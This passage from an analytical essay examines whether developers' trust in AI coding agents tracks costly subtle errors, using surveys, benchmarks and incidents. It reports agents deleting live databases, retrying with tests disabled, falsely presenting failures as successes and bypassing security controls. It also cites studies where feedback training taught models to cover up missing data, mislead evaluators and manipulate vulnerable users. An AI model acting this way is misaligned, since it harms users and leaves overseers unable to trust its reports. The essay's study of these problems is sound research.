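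Results from an automated scanner give some support to the second possibility. Per line of code kept, vibe coding sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities as sessions where people wrote all the code, and 3.2 times as many as sessions where people and agents wrote it together. This doesn't show that less scrutiny caused the flaws, because developers may also choose vibe coding for projects where security matters less. But users did keep more of the code in the vibe coding sessions, where it was least secure.

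### What developers say about trust

In a survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The most common frustration, encountered by 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% complained that debugging AI-written code took more time.

The 66% figure covers only the subtle failures that developers eventually noticed. Some of these almost-right answers must have failed a test within seconds, while others may have taken days to track down. The figure leaves out the worst ones, which nobody has found yet. A developer who has never noticed an almost-right answer may have a very good tool or may not be checking its output.

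In the following year's survey (Stack Overflow, 2026), more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before, largely because the question had changed. In 2025, people chose between trusting and distrusting the output, highly or somewhat. In 2026, they chose the conditions under which they would trust it, and the 87% includes the 16% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. Many of those people might have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. The share with a favourable view of AI tools rose only from 60% to 62%.

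Our World in Data also cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

Almost half of the survey's respondents (48%) said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Trusting what is easy to verify is sensible in principle, but whether it works depends on how well people judge what is easy to verify. For example, code that totals a bill looks easy to check with a calculator, but this check would expose the billing fault only if the bill included a refund.

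Developers also keep agents away from some of the work where an error would do the most harm. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users work with coding agents, but only 20% use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This limits the damage from a destructive command but does much less about a subtle failure in the code, since faulty billing code does the same harm whether a person or an agent deploys it.

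### After a conspicuous incident

Surveys and averages give little information about the failures that people remember for years. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build programs by describing them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but that instruction was the only safeguard.

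Keeping the agent's working database separate from the live one would have prevented the loss whether or not the agent followed instructions, but it would not have made the agent's other work more accurate. When questioned, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no data, which is weak evidence of what went wrong. But if the agent did delete the data because it misread an empty result, the same misreading could lead an agent to make up the missing records or report a total of zero, and separate databases would not prevent those errors.

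A similar incident occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses and was using Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the company spent 30 hours in crisis. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) credits the cloud provider, Railway, with resolving the crisis, although PocketOS also had to rebuild some of its data by hand.

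According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. Railway accepted a command to delete everything without asking for confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and issued access tokens with such broad permissions that an agent working in a test environment could reach the live one.

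This was a reasonable reaction, and it complicates the idea that a conspicuous failure mainly reduces trust in the agent. Crane also came to distrust the infrastructure, where the faults were easier to identify and correct. His complaints suggest three repairs: confirmation before deletion, separate backups and narrower permissions. All three would make the next destructive mistake less severe. Separate backups would also help with a subtle error that corrupted customer records, if someone noticed it before the good copies expired. None of the three would help anyone notice a slightly wrong rental price.

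Anthropic has described its response to its own agents' failures in much more detail. Its internal log of misbehaviour includes agents deleting remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and trying to alter a live database. The company attributes these failures to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user had not intended. Auto mode is partly a response to these failures. Before a potentially risky action goes ahead, a second model checks whether it is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

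Besides the most conspicuous errors, the check blocks some actions that would be easy to miss, such as publishing a confidential report on a public site because an upload to an internal drive had failed. It also stops an agent that fails a pre-release software test from trying again with the test turned off, which could hide a failure that had been visible.

But auto mode screens actions for danger and does not assess whether the work is correct. Edits to files inside the project, such as the billing fault, skip the second model because the user can review them later. The second model also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they cannot sway the decision, which is a good defence against persuasive excuses but leaves the check unable to catch a false report of success.

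Preventing dangerous actions may even make subtle failures easier to miss. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) than those who do not. These customers may already have been more productive. But if auto mode does increase output, reviewers will have about a quarter more pull requests to read, and each will get less attention unless they spend more time reviewing.

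The Replit, PocketOS and Anthropic cases are a small, biased sample because the press reports on deleted databases but not on slightly wrong invoices. They suggest that companies tend to respond to a conspicuous failure by fixing what made it possible or so damaging. That is sensible, but it mostly leaves people to find subtle failures as they did before.

### The missing comparison

No published study of usage logs appears to have compared how the same people oversee an agent before and after a conspicuous failure. That comparison would most directly test whether a failure changes how people check agents in ordinary work, and the existing evidence is a poor substitute. Anthropic compares users by experience, and Baumann and colleagues count objections without following what each user did next.

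In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), chatbot users described how false answers had affected their trust. Of these users, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some also began to doubt earlier answers. One participant, who had just seen an example of a false answer in the survey, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Others said they had begun to question answers more critically. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks similar questions about agents, including whether people would delegate the same kind of task again.

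People's answers about how they oversee agents describe what they remember or expect, and programmers who feel they have checked code thoroughly often miss defects. A good study of usage logs would start with a clear failure, such as a crash or an unwanted deletion, and follow the user for some weeks before and after it. It would record whether she approved fewer actions, spent longer reading changes or ran tests of her own, and whether she did so only for the kind of work that had failed. It would also need to compare her with similar users who had no such failure, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, and people may check hard tasks more carefully anyway.

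Some of the data already exist. Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time, and Baumann and colleagues' public records connect each conversation with the code that the user kept. Errors that users missed are harder to find because logs do not mark them. The security scans in *SWE-chat* could help detect one type of subtle failure. To find wrong totals and misleading reports, researchers would have to audit a sample of accepted work or wait for bug reports.

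## Whether trust changes follow the errors that cost most

An agent's errors cost the user money and cost the agent some of the user's trust. If trust were a good guide to damage, the two losses would rise together, and researchers could test this by comparing them for each kind of error. An error that nobody notices leaves trust unchanged, so the average effect of an error on trust has two parts:

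average loss of trust = noticeability × loss of trust when the user notices

Trust follows cost if this average, divided by the severity of the error, is about the same for every kind of error.

### Two invented agents

Suppose agents A and B each complete 1,000 tasks. Conspicuous errors cost $200 each, perhaps for the time spent cleaning up after a crash, and the user always notices them. Subtle errors cost $5,000 each, and the user notices one in ten.

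| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 5 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 5 |
| Errors the user notices | 5 + 2 = 7 | 20 + 0.5 = 20.5 |
| Total cost | $1,000 + $100,000 = $101,000 | $4,000 + $25,000 = $29,000 |

The user notices almost three times as many errors from B, but A's errors cost about three and a half times as much in total. These totals assume that nobody corrects the errors. If the user fixed every error she noticed, and the fixes were free, the remaining errors would still cost $90,000 for A and $22,500 for B.

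A user who judges agents by the number of errors would misjudge them even if she noticed every error, because each agent made 25. Weighing the errors she notices by their cost would work better. It would give totals of $11,000 for A and $6,500 for B, which are both far too low but in the right order. However, this method requires a long record. After 100 tasks, about 82% of A's users would not have noticed any subtle errors, so they would have no expensive errors to weigh.

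People cannot make up for the subtle errors they miss by reacting strongly to the few they notice. Here, a subtle error costs 25 times as much as a conspicuous one, and the user notices only one in ten. For trust to follow cost, each subtle error she notices would have to lower her trust 250 times as much as a conspicuous one does, which is a larger difference than any rating scale can record.

Engineers avoid part of this problem by calculating risk directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well on average. However, they still count a high-severity violation only four times as much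 as a low-severity one. In their customer-service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a customer could easily overlook.

Few experiments have varied the mix of errors while holding the total constant. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* did so with an automated aid for recognising targets. The researchers expected people to trust the aid less when more of its errors were false alarms, which are easier to notice than missed targets, but trust did not differ between the two versions. This result weakens the case that trust follows noticeability, but it doesn't suggest that trust follows cost either. Missing a target and firing at a false alarm have very different consequences for a soldier, and which is more likely can't be inferred from the aid's total error rate.

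### When one conspicuous failure should change a user's mind

As with the deleted folder, a large loss of trust after an error that did little harm can be reasonable if the error is a sign of more harmful ones elsewhere. That depends on whether, among the agents a user might have, those that make more conspicuous errors also tend to make more subtle ones.

In one hypothetical world, 80% of agents are careful and 20% are careless, and the careless ones make more conspicuous errors and more subtle ones. In the other, agents that make more conspicuous errors make fewer subtle ones, because half of the agents stop with an error message when data is missing and the other half fill the gap with a guess. In both worlds, the user doesn't know which type of agent she has, and she sees one conspicuous failure in a single task.

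| | Careful or careless | One kind traded for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Types of agent | 80% with 0.5% conspicuous and 1% subtle errors; 20% with 5% and 10% | 50% with 0.5% conspicuous and 10% subtle errors; 50% with 5% and 1% |
| Expected rate of subtle errors before the failure | 80% × 1% + 20% × 10% = 2.8% | 50% × 10% + 50% × 1% = 5.5% |
| Chance of a conspicuous failure | 80% × 0.5% + 20% × 5% = 1.4% | 50% × 0.5% + 50% × 5% = 2.75% |
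| Chance, after the failure, that the agent is the type with 5% conspicuous errors | 1% ÷ 1.4% = 71% | 2.5% ÷ 2.75% = 91% |
| Expected rate of subtle errors after the failure | 29% × 1% + 71% × 10% = 7.4% | 9% × 10% + 91% × 1% = 1.8% |

In the careful-or-careless world, if a subtle error costs $5,000, the conspicuous failure raises the expected cost of subtle errors from $140 to about $371 per task. If the user carried on as before, her expected loss on the next task alone would exceed the $200 she lost to the failure. Anyone who compared her loss of trust with only that $200 would wrongly conclude that she had overreacted.

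In the other world, the same failure suggests that her agent stops instead of guessing, and so makes fewer subtle errors. She might still be annoyed by how often it stops, but she should check its finished work less.

After 50 tasks without a conspicuous failure, the expected rate of subtle errors falls to 1.2% in the careful-or-careless world but rises to 9.2% in the other. Someone who relaxes after a run of smooth results is therefore making an assumption about how conspicuous and subtle errors are related, usually without realising it.

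### How the two kinds of error go together in real agents

The best data come from tests of whether agents write secure code, because a program can do everything the user asked and still let an attacker in. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

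| Agent | Code that did not work | Share of working code that was vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 8.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 10.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.9% | 72.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.9% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.4% | 75.5% |

The two columns are almost uncorrelated (about −0.07). DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to produce working code three times as often as Kimi-K3, but the code it did get working was less likely to be vulnerable. Six agents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Every task contained a trap, so the vulnerable shares are much higher than they would be in ordinary work. Some of the broken code would also have seemed to work to a user who tried it only briefly. Even so, a user would learn very little about the security of these agents' code from how often it broke.

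When the same agent did different jobs, the jobs with more broken code often had fewer vulnerabilities in the code that worked. When GPT-5.6-Sol filled in missing functions, 6% of its attempts did not work and 79% of the working ones were vulnerable. When it rebuilt larger parts of a program, 15% did not work and 64% of the working ones were vulnerable. Failing on the riskier jobs does not fully explain this, because on the 52 scenarios that all six agents completed at every scale, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that were secure still rose from 23% to 42%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original flaw, while one writing a whole module chooses its own safeguards.

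The agents failed most often on code that manages memory, where 56% of their working solutions were vulnerable. They failed about half as often on code that could expose private information, but 99% of their working solutions there were vulnerable. A user who reacted to the failures by checking the memory code most closely would have focused on working code that was less likely to be vulnerable.

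*SecureVibeBench* (2025) seems to support the careful-or-careless view. Agents that wrote more working code also tended to write more code that was both working and secure. Some of that relationship is automatic, because only working code can count as both. There were also exceptions. Two pairs of agents wrote working code at similar rates, but their rates of secure solutions were about 9% for one pair and 14% for the other.

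Progress seems to have reduced conspicuous errors more than subtle ones. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the best agent solved 57% of tasks, and 79% of those solutions were insecure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote much more working code than its predecessor without a matching improvement in security. If this pattern continues, users will see fewer conspicuous failures, but the working code will be about as vulnerable as before.

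A user who checks only whether code works can also change an agent's rate of subtle errors without seeing any difference. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to every task asking for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code that was vulnerable fell from 72% to 47%, while the share of its code that worked hardly changed.

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a similar request did make code more secure but less likely to work. Claude Code attempted 48 tasks five times each, once with instructions that stressed working code and once with instructions that also asked for security. The request for security roughly doubled the share of code that did not work, from 5.8% to 11.2%, and cut the share that worked but was insecure from 7.5% to 0.9%. The second set of instructions produced working, secure code slightly more often, but a user who judged by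 conspicuous failures would have preferred the first.

### When an agent gives up instead of guessing

The tradeoff is clearest when an agent can either give up or deliver a wrong result. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 software repairs five times each.

| Model | Submitted no fix | Submitted a wrong fix | Submitted a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 20% | 50% |
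| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3% | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 56% | 44% |

Gemini resembles the invented agent B, and GPT-5 resembles agent A. Gemini submitted no fix in almost a third of its runs, which any user would notice, while GPT-5 always submitted one. But Gemini fixed more bugs and submitted far fewer wrong fixes.

Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining, but it may have just got stuck, because it had been repeating the same commands on all five tasks where it never submitted a fix. Either way, the user knows that the bug is still there. The overall pattern depends heavily on Gemini, though. The other three models nearly always submitted a fix, and their rates of wrong fixes ranged from 32% to 81%, so users could learn almost nothing about them from the lack of conspicuous failures.

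Tests of factual knowledge show the same trade-off, although they involve single answers, not agents' work. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), models answered 6,000 difficult questions and could decline when unsure. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got about 39 right and 49 wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16 right and 22 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 62. A user would find Haiku much less helpful, but it would mislead her less than half as often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each scored 38.8% for correct answers, but one answered 30% of questions wrongly and the other 59%, because the first declined far more often.

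Those models are old now. The leading ones answer more questions correctly and guess less, but the most accurate model is still not the one that guesses least. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. When models did not answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon was the least likely to give a false answer, doing so 4% of the time.

Whether a failure is conspicuous can also depend on what the agent reports afterwards. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, such as a refund that the agent never issued. The share of failures that the agent presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If two agents with these rates each failed 100 tasks, their reports could reveal up to 87 failures by the first but only 21 by the second, so the more honest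 agent could look about four times worse.

In a separate set of app-based tasks with older models, the share of failures that were falsely reported was highest on easy tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. This is unfortunate because people expect agents to succeed on easy tasks and presumably check that work less.

Successes can also hide problems. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that between 27% and 78% of the successes recorded in a customer-service benchmark involved violations of procedure, and that the pattern of violations differed for each model.

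These results don't support a general rule that agents with many conspicuous failures also make many subtle errors. The type of failure seems to matter more than the number. When an agent stops and admits it can't find the refund records, the user has some reason to trust the work it does finish. If it crashes or deletes the wrong folder instead, she may be right to suspect carelessness.

Suspicion is more justified within a single project, where later code may build on the error, as in *FeatureArc*. But this is a better reason to recheck the project than to distrust the agent everywhere.

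### What users report about agents' failures

Dollar costs are rarely reported outside invented examples, so the closest evidence on whether users notice the worst failures is how serious they consider each kind. *Babysitting AI Agents* collects reports of failures and users' ratings of them. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, then used a language model to find 6,623 examples in 4,367 of the posts.

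| Type of failure | Share of examples | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Keep running long after it stops making progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignore an explicit instruction |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Report an edit it never made |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Bypass a security control that is in its way |
| Poor social behaviour | 6.8% | Flatter the user or sound too certain |
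| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveal other customers' names |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | Mark a support ticket as resolved too early |

The shares measure what people chose to post about, which is probably very different from what happens most often. People complain online about failures they noticed and found annoying. The researchers also left out failures of pure ability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem, so the billing fault would count only if the agent had also, for example, claimed to have handled refunds.

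In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. Each participant read short scenarios based on real posts for five of the categories, which gave 365 ratings. Participants said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again.

Before reading any scenarios, participants tried to recall a failure they had experienced. Only 36 described a specific one, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 categories. Once participants had read the scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one of them. For example, 13 of 16 people had met an agent that was excessively flattering or apologetic, but nobody had mentioned this unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure had almost no relationship with how many had experienced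 it (rank correlation −0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match).

This means asking users for their worst experience is a bad way to find out what usually goes wrong. It doesn't prove that people forget most failures, since each person described just one, and 36 stories across 23 categories would give a poor estimate of how often each kind of failure happens even if everyone had a perfect memory.

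The scenarios helped people recognise failures they had noticed at the time, but could not reveal the ones they had missed. Categories that people rated as easier to notice tended to be those that more people had experienced (a correlation of 0.46). Only 5 of 17 people had known an agent to bypass a security control, and only 1 of 14 had known one to expose information. These failures may be rare, or they may happen more often than users realise.

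### Severe failures that users expect to miss

Participants tended to judge the more serious types of failure to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. They rated the severity of bypassing security controls at 4.24 out of 5 and exposing information at 4.14. They rated asking for permission unnecessarily at 1.93 and stopping before finishing at 2.35, both of which are easy to notice.

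If actual harm follows the same pattern, the invented comparison between A and B resembles real use. Users would form their opinions from a sample of errors that leaves out a disproportionate share of the more harmful ones.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence of this than it first appears. The same people rated severity and noticeability, so they may have considered a failure more serious because it was hard to notice. That would be sensible, since a leak that goes unnoticed for months can do more harm than one that someone stops the same day. But part of the correlation would then reflect how people think about hidden failures, rather than separate evidence about which failures do more harm. No one measured whether people would actually miss these failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the position of any one category is also uncertain.

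### Described and experienced failures

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.6 points less severe than people who had only read about it but found it plausible. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher. The analysis accounted for differences between people and between categories of failure, so these gaps did not arise simply because people had experienced milder categories.

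The researchers compare this with the description-experience gap in research on risky choices, in which people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. The gap arises partly because small samples often miss rare events. If an agent makes an expensive error in 2% of tasks, for instance, a user who notices every such error still has a 55% chance of seeing none in 30 tasks. She could then learn of the danger by reading the error rate, but not from her own experience.

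That explanation doesn't fit the survey very well, because the people with experience had all seen the failure at least once. More likely, the cases they had seen were mild. Someone who caught an agent exceeding its instructions and undid the changes in five minutes will remember a nuisance, while someone reading a scenario has to imagine how badly things might have gone.

People can also report only the failures they noticed, so those with experience unsurprisingly considered them easier to notice. Some who said they had never experienced a failure may have had one without noticing. The survey recruited frequent agent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part.

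Whatever the reason, these experienced users were mostly ready to carry on, which complicates the premise that conspicuous failures lower trust too much. If the cases they had noticed were milder than the ones they had missed, experience may have made them too relaxed about all such cases.

Experience may still change how people check an agent's work. One participant's agent changed more than he had asked for, so he threw away the changes and redid the work himself. He rated the failure as only slightly serious and said he was somewhat likely to delegate again. But he began to review every change before accepting it, "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed". This habit could help him catch many kinds of subtle errors.

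More generally, participants adapted their response to the failure, tending to restrict permissions after an agent overstepped its authority and to check its work by hand after it misreported something. Discovering that a report was misleading therefore seems to prompt the kind of checking that could expose other subtle failures.

### Noticing and priorities

Users appear to care about severe failures that are hard to see, once someone tells them about the failures. When participants read about an agent bypassing a security control, they rated their willingness to delegate again at 2.14 out of 5, significantly lower than for the other types of failure. In Freel and colleagues' image experiment, participants who learned of every mistake also lost more trust over the severe ones.

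This suggests that trust fails to track the most harmful errors mostly because people don't notice them. A user who has never seen a security flaw may react strongly if someone shows it to her. If she cared less about security than about spelling, she would dismiss the flaw and keep complaining about the misspelled button. Information would help users who haven't noticed a serious error, but it would do little for users who don't consider the error important.

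Priorities can't be ruled out entirely, because how severe people think a failure is may differ a lot from how much they lose by it. One participant lost time redoing his agent's work but still rated the failure near the bottom of the scale. Another threw out an overengineered change and called the failure "not at all serious". Ratings from 1 to 5 also compress large differences. The gap between 2 and 4 might represent twice the loss or a thousand times the loss, and the survey can't be used to tell which.

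Stated intentions are also weak evidence of what users would do. Users can easily tell a researcher that they would stop delegating to an agent that bypassed a security control, but stopping is much harder when the agent does half their work and the deadline is tomorrow. Finding out what they would do would require showing them the subtle failures in their own agents' past work, along with the actual consequences, and then observing whether they changed what they delegated or how they checked it.

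## How punishing visible errors could reward cosmetic behaviour

Users who never learn about an agent's subtle failures still react to the conspicuous ones. They click thumbs-down, switch to a competitor or add a line to the agent's instructions. The last premise of the argument under test is that these reactions shape agents. The argument concludes that they push agents toward cosmetic behaviour, which could happen in three ways, each under certain conditions.

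| Route | How reactions reach the agent | Cosmetic behaviour results if |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The developer rewards a model for work that people rate highly or keep | People rate some wrong work above honest work, the model sometimes produces such work, and other rewards don't outweigh the ratings |
| **Product decisions** | The company changes the agent, or chooses between versions, because of complaints and cancellations | Complaints are mostly about conspicuous failures, and hiding a failure is easier than preventing it |
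| **Users' instructions** | A user tells the agent what not to do again | The agent can obey without fixing the cause, and the user doesn't check how it obeyed |

### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe the incentive problem that arises when an employer gives a human worker several duties but can measure only some of them. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality if the factory can't judge quality. Teachers paid for test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing to drill the basic skills in the test.

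The starkest case is a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily tell whether the job finished on time, but can't measure attention to detail, without which the work is worthless. In the model, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to speed.

An invented example shows how the same incentive could affect an agent. Suppose the agent can spend eight hours checking each task. Without checking, it would make a conspicuous error in 20% of tasks and a subtle one in 10%. Checking divides each rate by one plus the hours spent on that kind of error. As with agents A and B earlier, a conspicuous error costs $200 and the user always notices it, while a subtle error costs $5,000 and she notices one in ten.

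| Hours on conspicuous errors | Hours on subtle errors | Conspicuous errors | Subtle errors | Errors the user notices | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 3% | $255 |
| 4 | 4 | 4% | 2% | 4.2% | $108 |
| 1 | 7 | 10% | 1.25% | 10.1% | $82.50 |

A user who rewards the agent for having few noticed errors will push it to spend seven hours preventing conspicuous errors, which costs her about three times as much as the opposite split. The agent hides nothing in this example. If it could also spend an hour suppressing error messages, it would reduce the number of noticed errors without preventing any, and she would reward that just as much as real prevention.

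In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan (2024) and Emmons, who studies training on human feedback, discuss two related patterns. Deceptive inflation means making performance look better than it is. Overjustification means spending effort on making good performance visible, as when an agent writes a ten-page account of tests it really did run. Overjustification deceives nobody, but it takes effort away from other work.

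The pull toward visible work depends on the two jobs competing for effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, whether the employer should reward the visible job at all depends on the sign of this expression:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the visible job and the hidden one. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one job makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the hidden job gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose extra visible effort is worth 1 and extra hidden effort is worth 5. If the ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the expression is 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, and the employer would do best to discourage visible work. If the ratio is −0.5, so that doing one job makes the other easier, the expression is 1 − 5 × (−0.5) = 3.5, and the employer should reward visible work strongly.

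The best case for punishing conspicuous errors is that the work of preventing them can also prevent subtle ones. An agent that runs its code on a month of real bills might find both a crash and a missing refund. If all eight hours in the example counted against both kinds of error, the rates would fall to 2.2% and 1.1%, and the user's narrow attention would do no harm. How often this happens is an empirical question. In Wu and colleagues' security tests, agents that wrote less broken code did not write less vulnerable code, so the two problems seem to share few causes there.

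The comparison with human workers is inexact because workers decide where to put effort, whereas training can make well-rewarded behaviour more common without the language model deciding anything. A fixed wage also has no close equivalent. In the economic model, workers on a fixed wage follow instructions up to a point because they don't mind some work, but a language model without a reward doesn't change. The closest a developer can get to a fixed wage is to give users' reactions less weight.

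### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this strengthens a fault. Their subject is sycophancy, which for them means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the central theorem applies to any behaviour. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

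original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard training pushes toward high rewards. A behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than answers that don't.

Suppose an agent covers up missing data in 20% of cases and reports it in the other 80%. Raters can't tell that data is missing, and because they like clean results, a cover-up earns a reward of 1 and an honest report earns 0. Training raises the share of cover-ups to 40% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 3. If raters could see the problem and preferred the honest report by the same margin, a β of 1 would cut cover-ups to 8%. An agent that never covered anything up would not start, because the formula can only reweight what the model already does. Shapira and colleagues also found in experiments that agreement often earned higher rewards and that these rewards shifted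 behaviour in every configuration.

The best-known attempt to test the effect on people is now mainly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own examples. After the models' training, the evaluators made more mistakes and accepted more of the incorrect work.

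| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, from people's judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, without using human ratings. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. It reasonably approximates the checking done by a user who tries a bill with only charges.

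The story results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs could explain much of the effect. The training had cut the stories so short that roughly 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model in one of the two story settings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. It had previously stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its training prompts were also cut short. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt whether the experiment measured how strongly that incentive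 operates in ordinary training.

In the buggy experiment, the judge hadn't seen the story and could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. A user who never thinks of refunds judges billing code in much the same way. But the model in that experiment couldn't see the story either, while an agent can usually open the refund records. Being right is therefore one way for the agent to earn approval, and once the bugs were fixed, training did make the model right more often.

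Approval can also reward the wrong thing because it comes too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that advised simulated customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1, and one who got the feature scored up to 1, depending on the price. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but their average score fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three had it.

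Satisfaction and real benefit both rose when the customers rated the advice after learning how the purchase had turned out. A larger language model played the customers during training, so this result shows more about the incentive than about human behaviour. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on people, who also did better and were more satisfied with the one trained on later ratings. Like the false 8K claim, the billing fault comes to light only after the work has been judged, because the customer doesn't complain until the month after the user approves the code.

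A few careless users may be enough to teach a model bad habits. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated feedback, and the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. Even when these tactics worked on only 2% of users, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A coding agent might similarly learn to write refund code carefully only for people who test refunds, although the experiment did not involve anyone checking code.

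However, preference training may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. It measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterwards. Preference training raised the scores in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Scores fell or stayed the same in the other five, and the average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point.

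This is good evidence that sycophancy can arise without users' approval, but weaker evidence that approval does no harm, because the models learned from fixed sets of preferred answers rather than from the reactions of millions of users. Developers may also choose example answers partly for how helpful they look, in which case a preference for appearances would influence training earlier.

### The GPT-4o rollback

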